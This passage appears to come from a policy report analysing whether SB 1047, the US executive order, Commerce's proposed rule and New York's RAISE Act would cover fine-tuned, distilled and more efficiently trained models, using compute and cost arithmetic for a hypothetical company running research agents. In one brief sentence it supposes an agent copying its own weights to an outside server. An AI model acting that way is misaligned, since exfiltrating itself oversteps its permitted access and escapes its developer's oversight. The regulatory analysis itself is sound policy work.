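Heim and Koessler assumed chips at $1.80 an hour, so their estimate implies about 3.9 million chip-hours a round. With the same chips, a round would cost more than $10 million if the rental price rose above about $2.57 an hour. At the $1.50 to $3 an hour that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-4.5, it would cost $5.8 million to $11.7 million. These figures use prices from about 2024, and lower prices would put a round further below the $10 million threshold. Because each developer would have assessed the price itself, two careful companies could have reached different answers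 for the same round.

The derivative clause for fine-tuning was also narrow. At $7 million per 10^25 operations, it covered only fine-tuning that used between about 1.4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations. In *Guide to SB 1047* (August 2024), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by January 2027. In that case, any fine-tuning that met the clause's $10 million threshold would have exceeded its operations limit, so the clause would have covered nothing unless the state agency had raised that limit.

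The gap looks like a drafting mistake. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the June analysis, describes a draft whose derivative clause had no cost condition, and Foley's *California Dreamin* (2024) describes the July version the same way. The August amendments added the $10 million figure. Calvin explains that the figure was meant to protect open-source developers by ensuring that nobody who spent less than that on fine-tuning would count as a developer. That purpose required the figure only in the definition of a new covered model. Putting it in the derivative clause as well excluded models fine-tuned for less than $10 million from coverage.

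Someone could defend the result as deliberate because it spares the original developer from answering for thousands of small modifications by strangers, though it is odd that the developer would still have answered for a stranger's $15 million modification. Readers at the time also understood the bill differently. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that smaller fine-tunes remained the original developer's responsibility, and the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Given this history and the instruction to construe the bill liberally, a court might well have treated cheap fine-tunes as derivatives, though the company could have argued that a court should not rewrite plain words.

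The court might not have needed to repair the bill's wording to cover research agents. The bill refers to "a copy of a covered model that has been fine-tuned", so a fine-tuned copy is still a copy, and it becomes a derivative when the company combines it with agent software. The company could object that nearly every model runs alongside other software, so this reading would make the fine-tuning clause almost redundant. The objection is fair, but the drafters plainly accepted some overlap. They listed combining a model with software as one kind of "post-training modification", so even an agent with its original weights fits two of the descriptions.

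Counting the original training toward a fine-tuned version's total might also close the gap, but it would leave the separate test of 3 × 10^25 operations with no purpose, and courts try to avoid readings that make part of a law pointless. On this reading, a fine-tuned version of the base model would be a covered model in its own right, because it was trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The same would be true of every fine-tuned covered model, however small the change.

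The argument is stronger for fine-tuning that a developer does before first using its model. The bill does not define where initial training ends, and Zvi Mowshowitz counts a developer's own fine-tuning costs towards the $100 million. If the example company had finished its first round of fine-tuning before using any agents, that round could reasonably have counted as part of making the base model. It is much harder to make that case for a round based on six months of the agents' records.

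### Models that start below the threshold

The bill's fine-tuning clause applied only to a model that was already covered, so it would not have reached one that started at, say, 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning such a model would not have counted at all. But under the bill's main definition, the extra operations would most naturally have counted towards the model's initial training, as with any model trained in stages.

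Even then, the company could have trained its model much further before the bill covered it. Suppose the base model had used 5 × 10^25 operations. Five rounds would bring the total to exactly 10^26, but the bill required more than that. A sixth round would pass the operations figure, but at Heim and Koessler's price the whole model would have cost only about $77 million. The model would need ten rounds to pass both conditions, which would triple its original training compute.

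The case for applying the bill is weaker still if the company started from weights that another developer had published. Suppose one firm trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another added 7 × 10^25. The finished model would meet both conditions, but neither firm would have done enough training to count clearly as its developer. Calvin says the bill placed no obligations on a fine-tuner who did not personally use the full threshold amount of compute. He was discussing models that were already covered, but the same principle would help the second firm.

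### What a derivative's status would have changed

When one company fine-tuned another's model, these categories would have determined which of them was responsible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that responsibility passed to the fine-tuner at 3 × 10^25 operations. The example company trained the base model and does all the fine-tuning, so it would have been responsible either way, but the categories would have changed how much new work each version required.

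| Duty | Derivative | New covered model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | The base model's protocol has to cover it | Needed before the fine-tuning starts | The base model's protocol has to address fine-tuning risks |
| Danger assessment before research use | Of the base model | Of the new model | None |
| Statement within 30 days of first use | None, if the company filed one for the base model | Required | None |
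| Ban on use if the risk is unreasonable | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | Required | Required | None, unless the incident affects a covered model or derivative |

The most important difference is that before using a derivative, the developer had to assess whether "the covered model" could cause a critical harm, and the bill did not mention assessing the derivative itself. Suppose the company tested its base model in January and fine-tuned a version in June that was much better at finding software flaws. The ban would have applied to the June version, so the company would have needed some basis for judging its risk, but the clause on recording tests covered only the assessment of the base model.

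The protocol would have partly made up for this, because its testing procedure had to address fine-tuning of any size. The company also had to re-evaluate its safeguards every year, but agents that improve every few weeks could change a lot between reviews.

Penalties might have been lower for a new covered model than for a derivative. The bill based them on the computing "used to train the covered model". For a derivative, that meant the computing used to train the base model, which put the maximum for a first violation at about $21 million. For a new covered model made by fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations, the company could have argued that only the fine-tuning counted, which would have cut the maximum to about $2.1 million. That argument is not especially strong, since the new model also depends on all the earlier training, but the text does not rule it out.

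### Whether the five rounds add up

Each of the company's rounds uses a third of the 3 × 10^25 operations needed for a new covered model. Together they use 5 × 10^25, but the bill has no rule about adding up rounds. The table shows the result under the fine-tuning clauses alone, at $7 million per round.

| After round | Total fine-tuning | Total cost | If each round counts alone | If rounds add up |
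|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25 | $7 million | Neither | Neither |
| 2 | 2 × 10^25 | $14 million | Neither | Derivative |
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | $21 million | Neither | New covered model |
| 4 | 4 × 10^25 | $28 million | Neither | New covered model |
| 5 | 5 × 10^25 | $35 million | Neither | New covered model |

The company's best textual argument is that a new covered model comes from "fine-tuning a covered model", and after the second round the company would be fine-tuning a derivative. But the bill's definitions of "developer" and "fine-tuning" both mention fine-tuning a derivative, so the drafters seem to have expected that further work on a derivative could produce a new covered model. The cost condition also helps the company somewhat, because it uses the price "at the start of fine-tuning", which suggests a single operation with one starting date.

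Adding the rounds together is still the better reading when they all change the same weights. The fifth version is the product of all five rounds, so the computing used to fine-tune it would naturally be counted as 5 × 10^25 operations. Calvin also expected common-law standards to stop people from coordinating their fine-tuning runs to avoid the threshold. Those standards would be easier to apply to a single company that split one planned run into five than to several people acting together. A company that decided on each round only after seeing how the last one worked would have a better defence, because it would not have had a single planned run to split.

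The rounds of fine-tuning would not be counted together if the company made five specialised copies of the base model, such as one for writing code and another for preparing data. Each copy would have only 10^25 operations of fine-tuning. A company could build a varied set of agents this way without creating a new covered model.

### Fine-tuning under the order

The order's compute trigger does not mention fine-tuning, but section 4.6 does. That section told the Commerce Department to consult the public about the risks of people fine-tuning models with openly available weights. A company could argue that the drafters deliberately left fine-tuning out of the trigger. The mention in section 4.6 is weak evidence for this, because that section concerned what outsiders might do with a published model, and the trigger's phrase "trained using" is broad enough to include later training without naming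 each kind.

The question makes no difference for the example company, whose base model was at three times the threshold before any fine-tuning. The order had no separate category for derivatives and no minimum cost, so each new version was another model above 10^26 operations. The question would matter for a base model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, because two rounds of fine-tuning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

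Under the Commerce Department's proposed rule, a fine-tuning round of 10^25 operations counted as training but was only a tenth of the size that required notice. The rule's explanatory text in the Federal Register might have required more. Under that text, the seven quarterly affirmations that ended a company's reporting had to state that it had no "additions, updates, or changes" to its earlier information. A company that kept fine-tuning and retesting its agents could hardly have affirmed that. But the operative clause covered only new training runs or clusters above the thresholds.

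### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a rule for the order that would settle both whether fine-tuning counts and how to treat repeated rounds of it. Fine-tuning would count towards the 10^26 threshold only once it used more than 15% of the model's original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate".

Pistillo and Villalobos were worried about a developer who trains a model to just below the threshold and then fine-tunes it on general data, in effect finishing the training but calling it fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act deals with this by counting cumulative compute, including fine-tuning before deployment. Pistillo and Villalobos thought that approach would cover too much harmless work, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. This work would also have been hard to track, because the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified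 versions of Meta's Llama models.

They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra training that would detectably improve a model. Their calculation uses the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. From that paper's data, they estimate that a model's test loss has a standard deviation of about 1%. A fall of about 2%, or two standard deviations, would therefore show with 95% confidence that the model had really improved. If loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15, the compute needed for a 2% fall is:

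0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more than the original, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The calculation's weakness is that the exponent of about 0.15 in the Chinchilla formula applies only to the part of the loss above a floor of roughly 1.69, which more compute cannot lower. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for the Chinchilla model, so a 2% fall is about 0.04, or roughly 16% of the 0.25 that can still shrink. That would take about three times the compute, not 14.4% more. The 15% line may still be useful, but the scaling law does not support it in the way the derivation requires.

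Their illustration is also confusing. They write that models developed with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would fall within the American threshold, but adding 15% to that gives only about 1.7 × 10^25. The original training must have used about 8.7 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning of exactly 15% to bring the total to 10^26.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft of SB 1047 also had a relative test, under which a model stopped being a derivative when fine-tuning exceeded 25% of the original compute. The example company's five rounds total about 17% of its base model's compute, so they would pass the 15% threshold during the fifth round but stay below 25%. The final bill's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations is 10% of this base model's compute, but would be 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

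### What later training adds

The proposal assumes that fine-tuning below 15% rarely adds much. Pistillo and Villalobos cite research finding that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, but they mention a technique that greatly improved performance using 0.1% to 1% of pre-training compute. Reinforcement learning has since made that exception much more important.

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to its V3 base model raised the model's score on a difficult high-school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. DeepSeek later put the computing cost of this stage at about $200,000, roughly 4% of the cost of training V3. The example company's rounds are about the same relative size, at 3.3% each. A change like this would not count under the 15% rule.

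Competition mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can check the answers. The base model had also had little training in working through problems step by step, so some of the gain came from drawing out knowledge it already had. A later round of training would probably add less. But much of a research agent's work is also easy to check, and training an agent to get its code right more often makes it more useful, even if it could already do so in principle.

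The gains don't always appear in the measure behind the 15% figure. For example, a regulator tracking pre-training loss would have had almost no warning of the improvement across the three Claude Sonnet models that Kaplan compared.

The compute used in this later stage has also grown. DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that post-training its V3.2 model had taken more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. If Ord's figures for Grok 4 are right, xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. At that level, the 15% rule would count the later training, as it should. A simple cumulative count would also include it, along with the smaller rounds that the 15% rule leaves out.

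A cumulative count still measures only how much training a model had, not how much each round changed it. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed this problem when it compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4 with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without making it more capable, but the committee doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety after fine-tuning nearly a third the size of its initial training. It responded by letting a state agency revise the operations figure from 2027. The agency could have lowered the figure for fine-tuning, but once the $10 million condition was in the bill, a round costing less than that would still not have created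 a new covered model.

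## Would a successor trained on the model's outputs have been covered?

A student model that the example company trained from scratch on the outputs of its base model, the teacher, would almost certainly not have been covered by either measure. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations, about 6% of the threshold, and neither text counted the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. The answer changes if the student starts from the teacher's weights. In both cases the teacher itself stays above the threshold, even if nobody outside the company uses it.

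### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation begins with a large set of tasks. For a company that wants cheaper research agents, these might be bugs to fix, training runs to diagnose and published results to reproduce. The existing model, called the teacher, works through each task and writes out its reasoning and answer. Software then runs the code, checks the figures and discards failures. The company uses the remaining text to train a smaller network, called the student, whose weights start as random numbers. The student learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, and once trained it runs without the teacher.

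Another method, described in *StatLLaMA* (2026), trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. A teacher might give 60% to one token and 30% to another, and the whole list holds more information than the one token the teacher would have written. Outsiders often cannot see these probabilities, but a company can see those of its own model. It can also train the student on the teacher's activations, the intermediate values inside the network, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

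### How many operations it takes

The example company's student has 10^11 parameters in use and learns from 10^13 tokens. The teacher has twice as many parameters in use, so the two counting rules give:

Writing the text: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 operations

Training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

The total is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's price, it would cost about $7 million, compared with $210 million for the base model. The chips that run the company's 200,000 agents could generate all the text in under 12 days.

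Even this is a lot of compute to use for generating data. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* puts the compute used to generate data for Microsoft's phi-4 model at about 25% of its pre-training compute, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The figure for the example company's student is 67%, because the teacher generated every token.

Filtering raises the total, since the teacher has to write text that the student never sees.

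| Share of the teacher's text that the company keeps | Tokens the teacher writes | Operations to write them | Total with the student's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10^13 | 4 × 10^24 | 10^25 |
| One-tenth | 10^14 | 4 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| One twenty-fifth | 2.5 × 10^14 | 10^26 | 1.06 × 10^26 |

The training run in the last row exceeds 10^26 operations, but it would occupy all the agents' chips for about 290 days. A company that wanted a cheap student model would be unlikely to use that much compute.

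### Whether the teacher's operations count

Epoch AI identifies three uses of computing behind a distilled model: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce the data. Adding all three gives the example company's student 3.1 × 10^26 operations, well above the threshold, but without the teacher's training the total would fall below it.

The order does not mention distillation, so coverage depends on the words "trained using", which could reasonably include the operations that produced the data. If the company had the teacher write 10^13 tokens solely to train the student, generating them was a step in the training, much as generating a model's own attempts is in reinforcement learning. The European Union counts the generation of synthetic data as part of training, although Epoch AI reads the order as leaving it out. The proposed rule's definition of training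 as a "process" would have given an official the strongest case for coverage when the teacher supplied its probabilities during the student's run, because both models would have been running at the same time.

Counting the teacher's training is much harder to justify. Those operations set the teacher's weights, and the student has none of those weights. If the operations counted, a tiny model trained on one page of the base model's text would be treated as having used 3 × 10^26 operations. So would any model whose developer had collected web pages containing some of that text. Since each student can teach another, the same operations would also count toward every later model in the chain.

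Published accounting principles support different answers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute* recommends counting models separately if their developer never trained them together, which favours the company. The same brief would exclude discarded versions of a model because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. That reason does not apply to a teacher model, since the student learns directly from its text, but the brief does not discuss teachers.

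*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) would instead count all the compute a project uses, except the compute behind open resources that already existed. The base model is not open, so whether its compute counted would depend largely on how "project" is defined. The company built that model to run its agents and could describe the student as a later, separate project.

### Why the student is probably not a derivative

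SB 1047 might also have covered the successor as a "covered model derivative". Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that two parts of that term's definition "could have included model reuse", their term for distillation and similar techniques. One part covered copies with "post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning", and the other covered copies combined with other software.

The main difficulty with the suggestion is that both parts begin with "a copy of a covered model" in AGORA's text of the bill. A student that starts from random numbers shares no weights with its teacher and may have a different number of layers, so calling it a copy greatly stretches the word. The bill also defines a post-training modification as "modifying the capabilities of a covered model", but distillation doesn't change the teacher.

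The clause on testing supports the same conclusion, because it refers to using a model to "make post-training modifications or create another covered model". If creating a new model were a kind of modification, the drafters would not have needed the second half of that phrase. The state could have appealed to the instruction to construe the bill liberally, and to the obvious purpose of covering models that inherit dangerous abilities. A court might have been somewhat sympathetic, but it would have had to read "copy" to include any model that behaves like the original.

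The case is different for a student that starts with the teacher's weights. A developer can remove half of a network's layers, keep the rest and train the smaller network to imitate the original. If the example company did this, the remaining weights would be a product of the base model's training.

| Where the student's weights start | Operations behind the weights | Under the order | Under SB 1047 |
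|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 6 × 10^24, or 10^25 with the data | Below the threshold | Probably neither a covered model nor a derivative |
| The base model with half its layers removed | About 3.06 × 10^26 | Above the threshold | Probably a derivative |
| Another firm's model, trained with 5 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25, or 1.5 × 10^25 with the data | Below the threshold | Probably neither |

Removing layers is a modification unrelated to fine-tuning, so the second student could be a derivative even though its further training costs only about $4 million. The company might argue that half a model is not a copy. That argument has some merit, but a court would probably have been reluctant to let a developer avoid the bill by deleting layers. The first two students could end up the same size with similar skills, and the company would have known before training which one came with legal duties.

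### What SB 1047 and the order could still have reached

Because the student is neither a covered model nor a derivative, the example company could have used it without a danger assessment. If an agent running on the student had copied its own weights to an outside server, the company would not have had to report it. The shutdown capability that the bill required would have stopped the base model but not the student.

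The student can replace its teacher in automated research. It needs half as many operations per token, so the chips that run 200,000 agents on the base model could run 400,000 on the student. The company could move all its research to agents the bill would not cover and use the covered model only to write training text.

SB 1047 would still have covered the teacher's role to some extent, because its definition of critical harm included harm that a covered model had "materially enabled". The definition excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software, "including other models", if the covered model had not materially contributed to the other software's ability to do harm. That exception suggests that a covered model's contribution to another model could count. If the student later helped someone attack a power grid with skills it had learned from the teacher, the state could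 have argued that the company's use of the teacher had enabled the attack. The state would have had to prove the connection, which is difficult when a student has learned from trillions of tokens.

Federal officials might have reached a successor more easily under the Commerce Department's proposed rule. A training run above 10^26 operations would have required a company to notify the department, but the department's follow-up questions had to cover the company's work on "dual-use foundation models". The definition of that term in the Federal Register lists size, generality and dangerous abilities but no operation count, so a student model with 10^11 parameters could meet it whatever its training compute. However, the department said it meant the rule for models that also met the technical conditions, which weakens this reading.

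What the company had to report would also have depended on when it planned the student. If it planned the student before giving notice of the base model's training, it would probably have had to mention the plan in its answers. If it thought of the student a year later and planned no other large run, it would only have had to affirm each quarter that it had nothing to report.

### How much ability passes to the student

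The legal gap matters because a student model can retain much of its teacher's ability. The best-known evidence is DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its R1 model. The company used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, against 79.8% for R1. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. When DeepSeek instead applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, the result scored only 47% on the AIME.

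The fine-tuning took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them would take about 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. But the students had already been trained before they learned from R1. The 32-billion-parameter student started from a Qwen model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Judging by the published sizes of that model and its training data, training it took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly as many as R1's own base model. The experiment shows that reasoning skill passes easily to a model that already knows a great deal, but it is weaker evidence about a student trained from scratch.

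For students with less prior training, distillation seems to save compute, but less than is usually claimed. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about a factor of ten. Several of their examples compare only the sizes of teacher and student, which is little evidence that the student is as good. Their chart of performance against compute shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI credits DistilBERT, a popular example, with 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the compute, but its developers initialized it with every other layer of the teacher, so it inherited weights as well as learning from the teacher's outputs.

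Recent experiments show that imitation alone can leave a student model behind its teacher, but that also using the results of the student's attempts can help it surpass the teacher. *Dr. OPD* (2026) distilled a Qwen model of four billion parameters into students of 1.7 billion. In the standard method, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher guides it token by token, which left a substantial gap between student and teacher. The improved method also used whether each attempt succeeded to decide which of the teacher's signals the student should follow more closely. A student trained this way averaged 35.0 in mathematics, higher than its teacher. When the teacher and student were the same size, the method raised the average from 34.1 to 36.0.

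A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. In *KDFP* (2026), replacing a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher with a 6.9-billion-parameter one largely failed to help, and the best result was 1.3% below the peak from the earlier tests. The larger teacher's internal representations were twice as wide as the student's, which made them hard to learn from. A student that learns only from text may not have this problem.

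Students can also acquire abilities that their training data does not obviously contain. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) investigates a finding by Huber and colleagues that students trained only on short texts could handle long ones because their teachers could. The ability passed to the students through the teachers' probabilities. A company that removed every dangerous subject from the training text therefore could not assume that the student had learned nothing dangerous.

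Most of these experiments use small models and tests with clear answers, and none measures performance on whole research projects. The example company's student has a better chance than most of approaching its teacher's ability, since it is half its teacher's size and learns from an enormous amount of text. It would probably do much of the agents' routine coding nearly as well as the base model, and reinforcement learning might improve it further on work that a program can check. It is unclear whether it would be as good at choosing which experiments to run.

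### A teacher that never leaves the company

Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that might hope to avoid regulation altogether by training an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never putting it on the market, and selling only student models below the threshold. They acknowledge that the plan depends on how thoroughly officials verify companies' reports and whether officials look for models that outsiders cannot use.

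Keeping a teacher model private and releasing only a student trained on its outputs would not have exempted a teacher above the compute threshold from either measure, because the first duties in both did not depend on release. A company that did not disclose such a teacher would have broken the rules, but it might not have been caught, because the student's users cannot see how many operations went into training the teacher.

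Llama 4 is a public example of a similar arrangement. Epoch AI notes that Meta trained the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Meta released the smaller models in April 2025, while Behemoth was still in training. Meta's published figures of 288 billion active parameters and about 30 trillion tokens imply roughly 5 × 10^25 operations for Behemoth. Neither Behemoth nor the smaller models would have been above the threshold.

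A broad reading of SB 1047's exemption for training would have mattered most for a teacher model used only to train other models, because the company could have released successive student models without ever having to assess the teacher for critical harm.

### Rules that would cover students

Pistillo and Villalobos propose two fixes. One would cover every model distilled from a model above the threshold, however little compute the distilled model used. The other would lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, which would bring the U.S. threshold to 10^25 operations.

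The lower threshold of 10^25 operations would still not cover the example company's student model. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations. Counting the operations the teacher used to write the training text raises the total to 10^25, but the order applied only to models that exceeded the threshold. Officials would also have to decide which models count as distilled, because developers now routinely include some AI-written text in their training data.

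Covering every model trained on a covered model's outputs would work here, but it would also bring in many weak models. A graduate student who trained a one-billion-parameter model on the base model's answers would owe the same duties as the company. Pistillo and Villalobos expect the burden on regulators to be small because fewer than 20 organisations had models trained with more than 10^25 operations at the end of 2024. That count is of little use in estimating the burden of this rule, which sets no minimum for the newly trained model. They concede in a note that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow significantly, and that a team of six built Orca, one of their examples.

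The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of these, if the new model's final training run cost more than $5 million.

The example company's student would have been close to the $5 million line. Training it costs about $4.2 million at Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 per chip-hour, and would pass $5 million at about $2.14. The cost of generating the training text would probably not have counted, because the act included only the final training run. The definition also covered only smaller students with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a company could have argued that its student was too weak to qualify. It left out a student's own students, because it applied only to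 students of the original large model.

The law firm Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) objected that the clause would trap start-ups, citing a company with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation. The objection overlooks that the act's duties fell only on large developers, which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. That condition would have exempted the start-up and the graduate student, but not the example company, which spent $210 million on the teacher alone.

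Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but complained in a memorandum of "broad compliance obligations" that lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her complaint concerned the bill as a whole. The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the distillation clause, Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) counts the original training run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model". That wording describes fine-tuning well but does not clearly describe a student model with new weights.

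## Would the thresholds have kept up with better algorithms and cheaper chips?

The thresholds probably would not have kept up for long. Better training methods reduce the number of operations a given capability requires, so a capability that once took more than 10^26 operations can eventually be reached with fewer. Officials could have lowered the compute threshold under either measure. But SB 1047 also covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, an amount no official could lower. As chips got cheaper, that condition would have excluded more and more models.

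Anyone who learns a better training method can use it to reduce training compute, but distillation does so only for developers with access to a strong teacher model.

### How long a capability stays above the threshold

Suppose a capability now takes C operations of training, the threshold is T, and each year the same capability needs g times fewer operations than the year before. After t years it needs C ÷ g^t operations. It reaches the threshold when:

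t = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

The example company's base model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could match that model with 10^26 operations one year later. If it improves tenfold a year, a developer could do so after about six months. Both measures applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so from then on a developer could have built an equally capable model without owing any duty for it.

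The example company's own better method cuts the compute needed for training fivefold, from 3 × 10^26 to 6 × 10^25 operations. That equals about 18 months of progress at the threefold rate, or a little over eight months at the tenfold rate. At Heim and Koessler's price, the new model would cost $42 million instead of $210 million. Neither measure would have covered the new model, although it is as capable as the base model.

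The government would still have known about this company because of its base model. It might not have known about a second company that learned the method from a former employee and used it to train its first large model.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers agree that efficiency improves quickly but disagree about the rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the main estimates. The last column below applies the formula to the base model's capability.

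| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Time until 10^26 operations are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 12 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | 7 months |
| Scher, 2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI's own best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 6 months |

The usual historical reference is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that pre-training had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and relates them to training compute. Its estimate of the yearly efficiency gain depends on which family of models is used to relate scores to compute. The estimate is fivefold with Meta's first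 LLaMA models and fourfold with LLaMA 2, though the range for LLaMA 2 extends down to no gain.

Scher used a simpler method. For each level of capability, he found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the requirement fell. The results vary greatly with how he combines the levels. The 60-fold yearly gain in the title of MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is an average with subjective weights, while the median is 16-fold. Because each level has so few models, one pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold.

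Ho and colleagues' 2024 statistical model relies on the false assumption that all companies had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original figure. None of the estimates fully captures improvements in reinforcement learning and other later training, because companies publish little about how much compute they use for such training.

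Other evidence supports a rate of several-fold a year. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which used the same amount of training compute but scored much lower on a general knowledge test. The comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also cites *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates about threefold from the prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Even at twofold, the slow end of most ranges, training a model to match the base model's capability would take only 10^26 operations after 19 months.

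A larger number from Epoch AI instead measures how fast the cost of running models has fallen. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the lowest cost of running a model to reach a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. That cost falls when training methods improve, but also when chips get cheaper, when models of the same ability get smaller, or when competition forces companies to cut prices.

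Prices also fall unevenly, by about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability. Using 13 in the formula would therefore treat a change in prices as a change in training.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, question what the historical figure means. They took a small modern transformer, removed improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most single improvements saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, an older recurrent design, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Adding published estimates for better data and other changes brought the total gain to about 76 times, far short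 of 22,000.

They attribute most of the difference to scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold over the range of sizes they tested. When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, where the trend among notable models stands for 2023, the total gain came to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

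This is reassuring about small developers, whose efficiency would have improved much more slowly than the headline rate, but less so about a threshold of 10^26 operations. The models that matter most for that threshold are just below it, large enough to benefit from methods that work best at scale.

The experiments also used models far smaller than these. The largest had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the results across about five orders of magnitude. They did not test changes in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may have produced most of the gain, and their study stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became so important. The finding that some gains grow with scale is convincing, but the figure of 2.1-fold a year is a rough extrapolation.

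If Gundlach and colleagues are right, efficiency should improve more slowly when training runs stop growing. The formula's g would then depend partly on how much companies spend, so a regulator could not assume that next year's rate would match last year's.

### What research agents might add

If agents double the pace at which methods improve, two years of progress take one year. A threefold yearly gain becomes ninefold, and the base model's capability reaches the threshold in six months instead of twelve.

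That is roughly the speed-up METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone would account for a 1.7-fold speed-up, and report that METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. At 1.7 times the normal pace, a threefold yearly gain becomes about 6.5-fold, and the twelve months become seven. But METR was estimating progress in what Anthropic's models can do, which depends on training compute and data as well as training efficiency. It did not publish a separate rate for training efficiency.

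Public examples of savings found by agents are scarce and mostly small. AlphaEvolve's improvement cut Gemini's training time by about 1%. It would take about 110 such savings, compounded, to cut a requirement to a third. The improvement made the same calculation run faster, which reduces the chip time a model needs but not the number of operations. The order's threshold counted operations, so a saving of this kind would have lowered the cost of a training run without changing whether the run reached the threshold.

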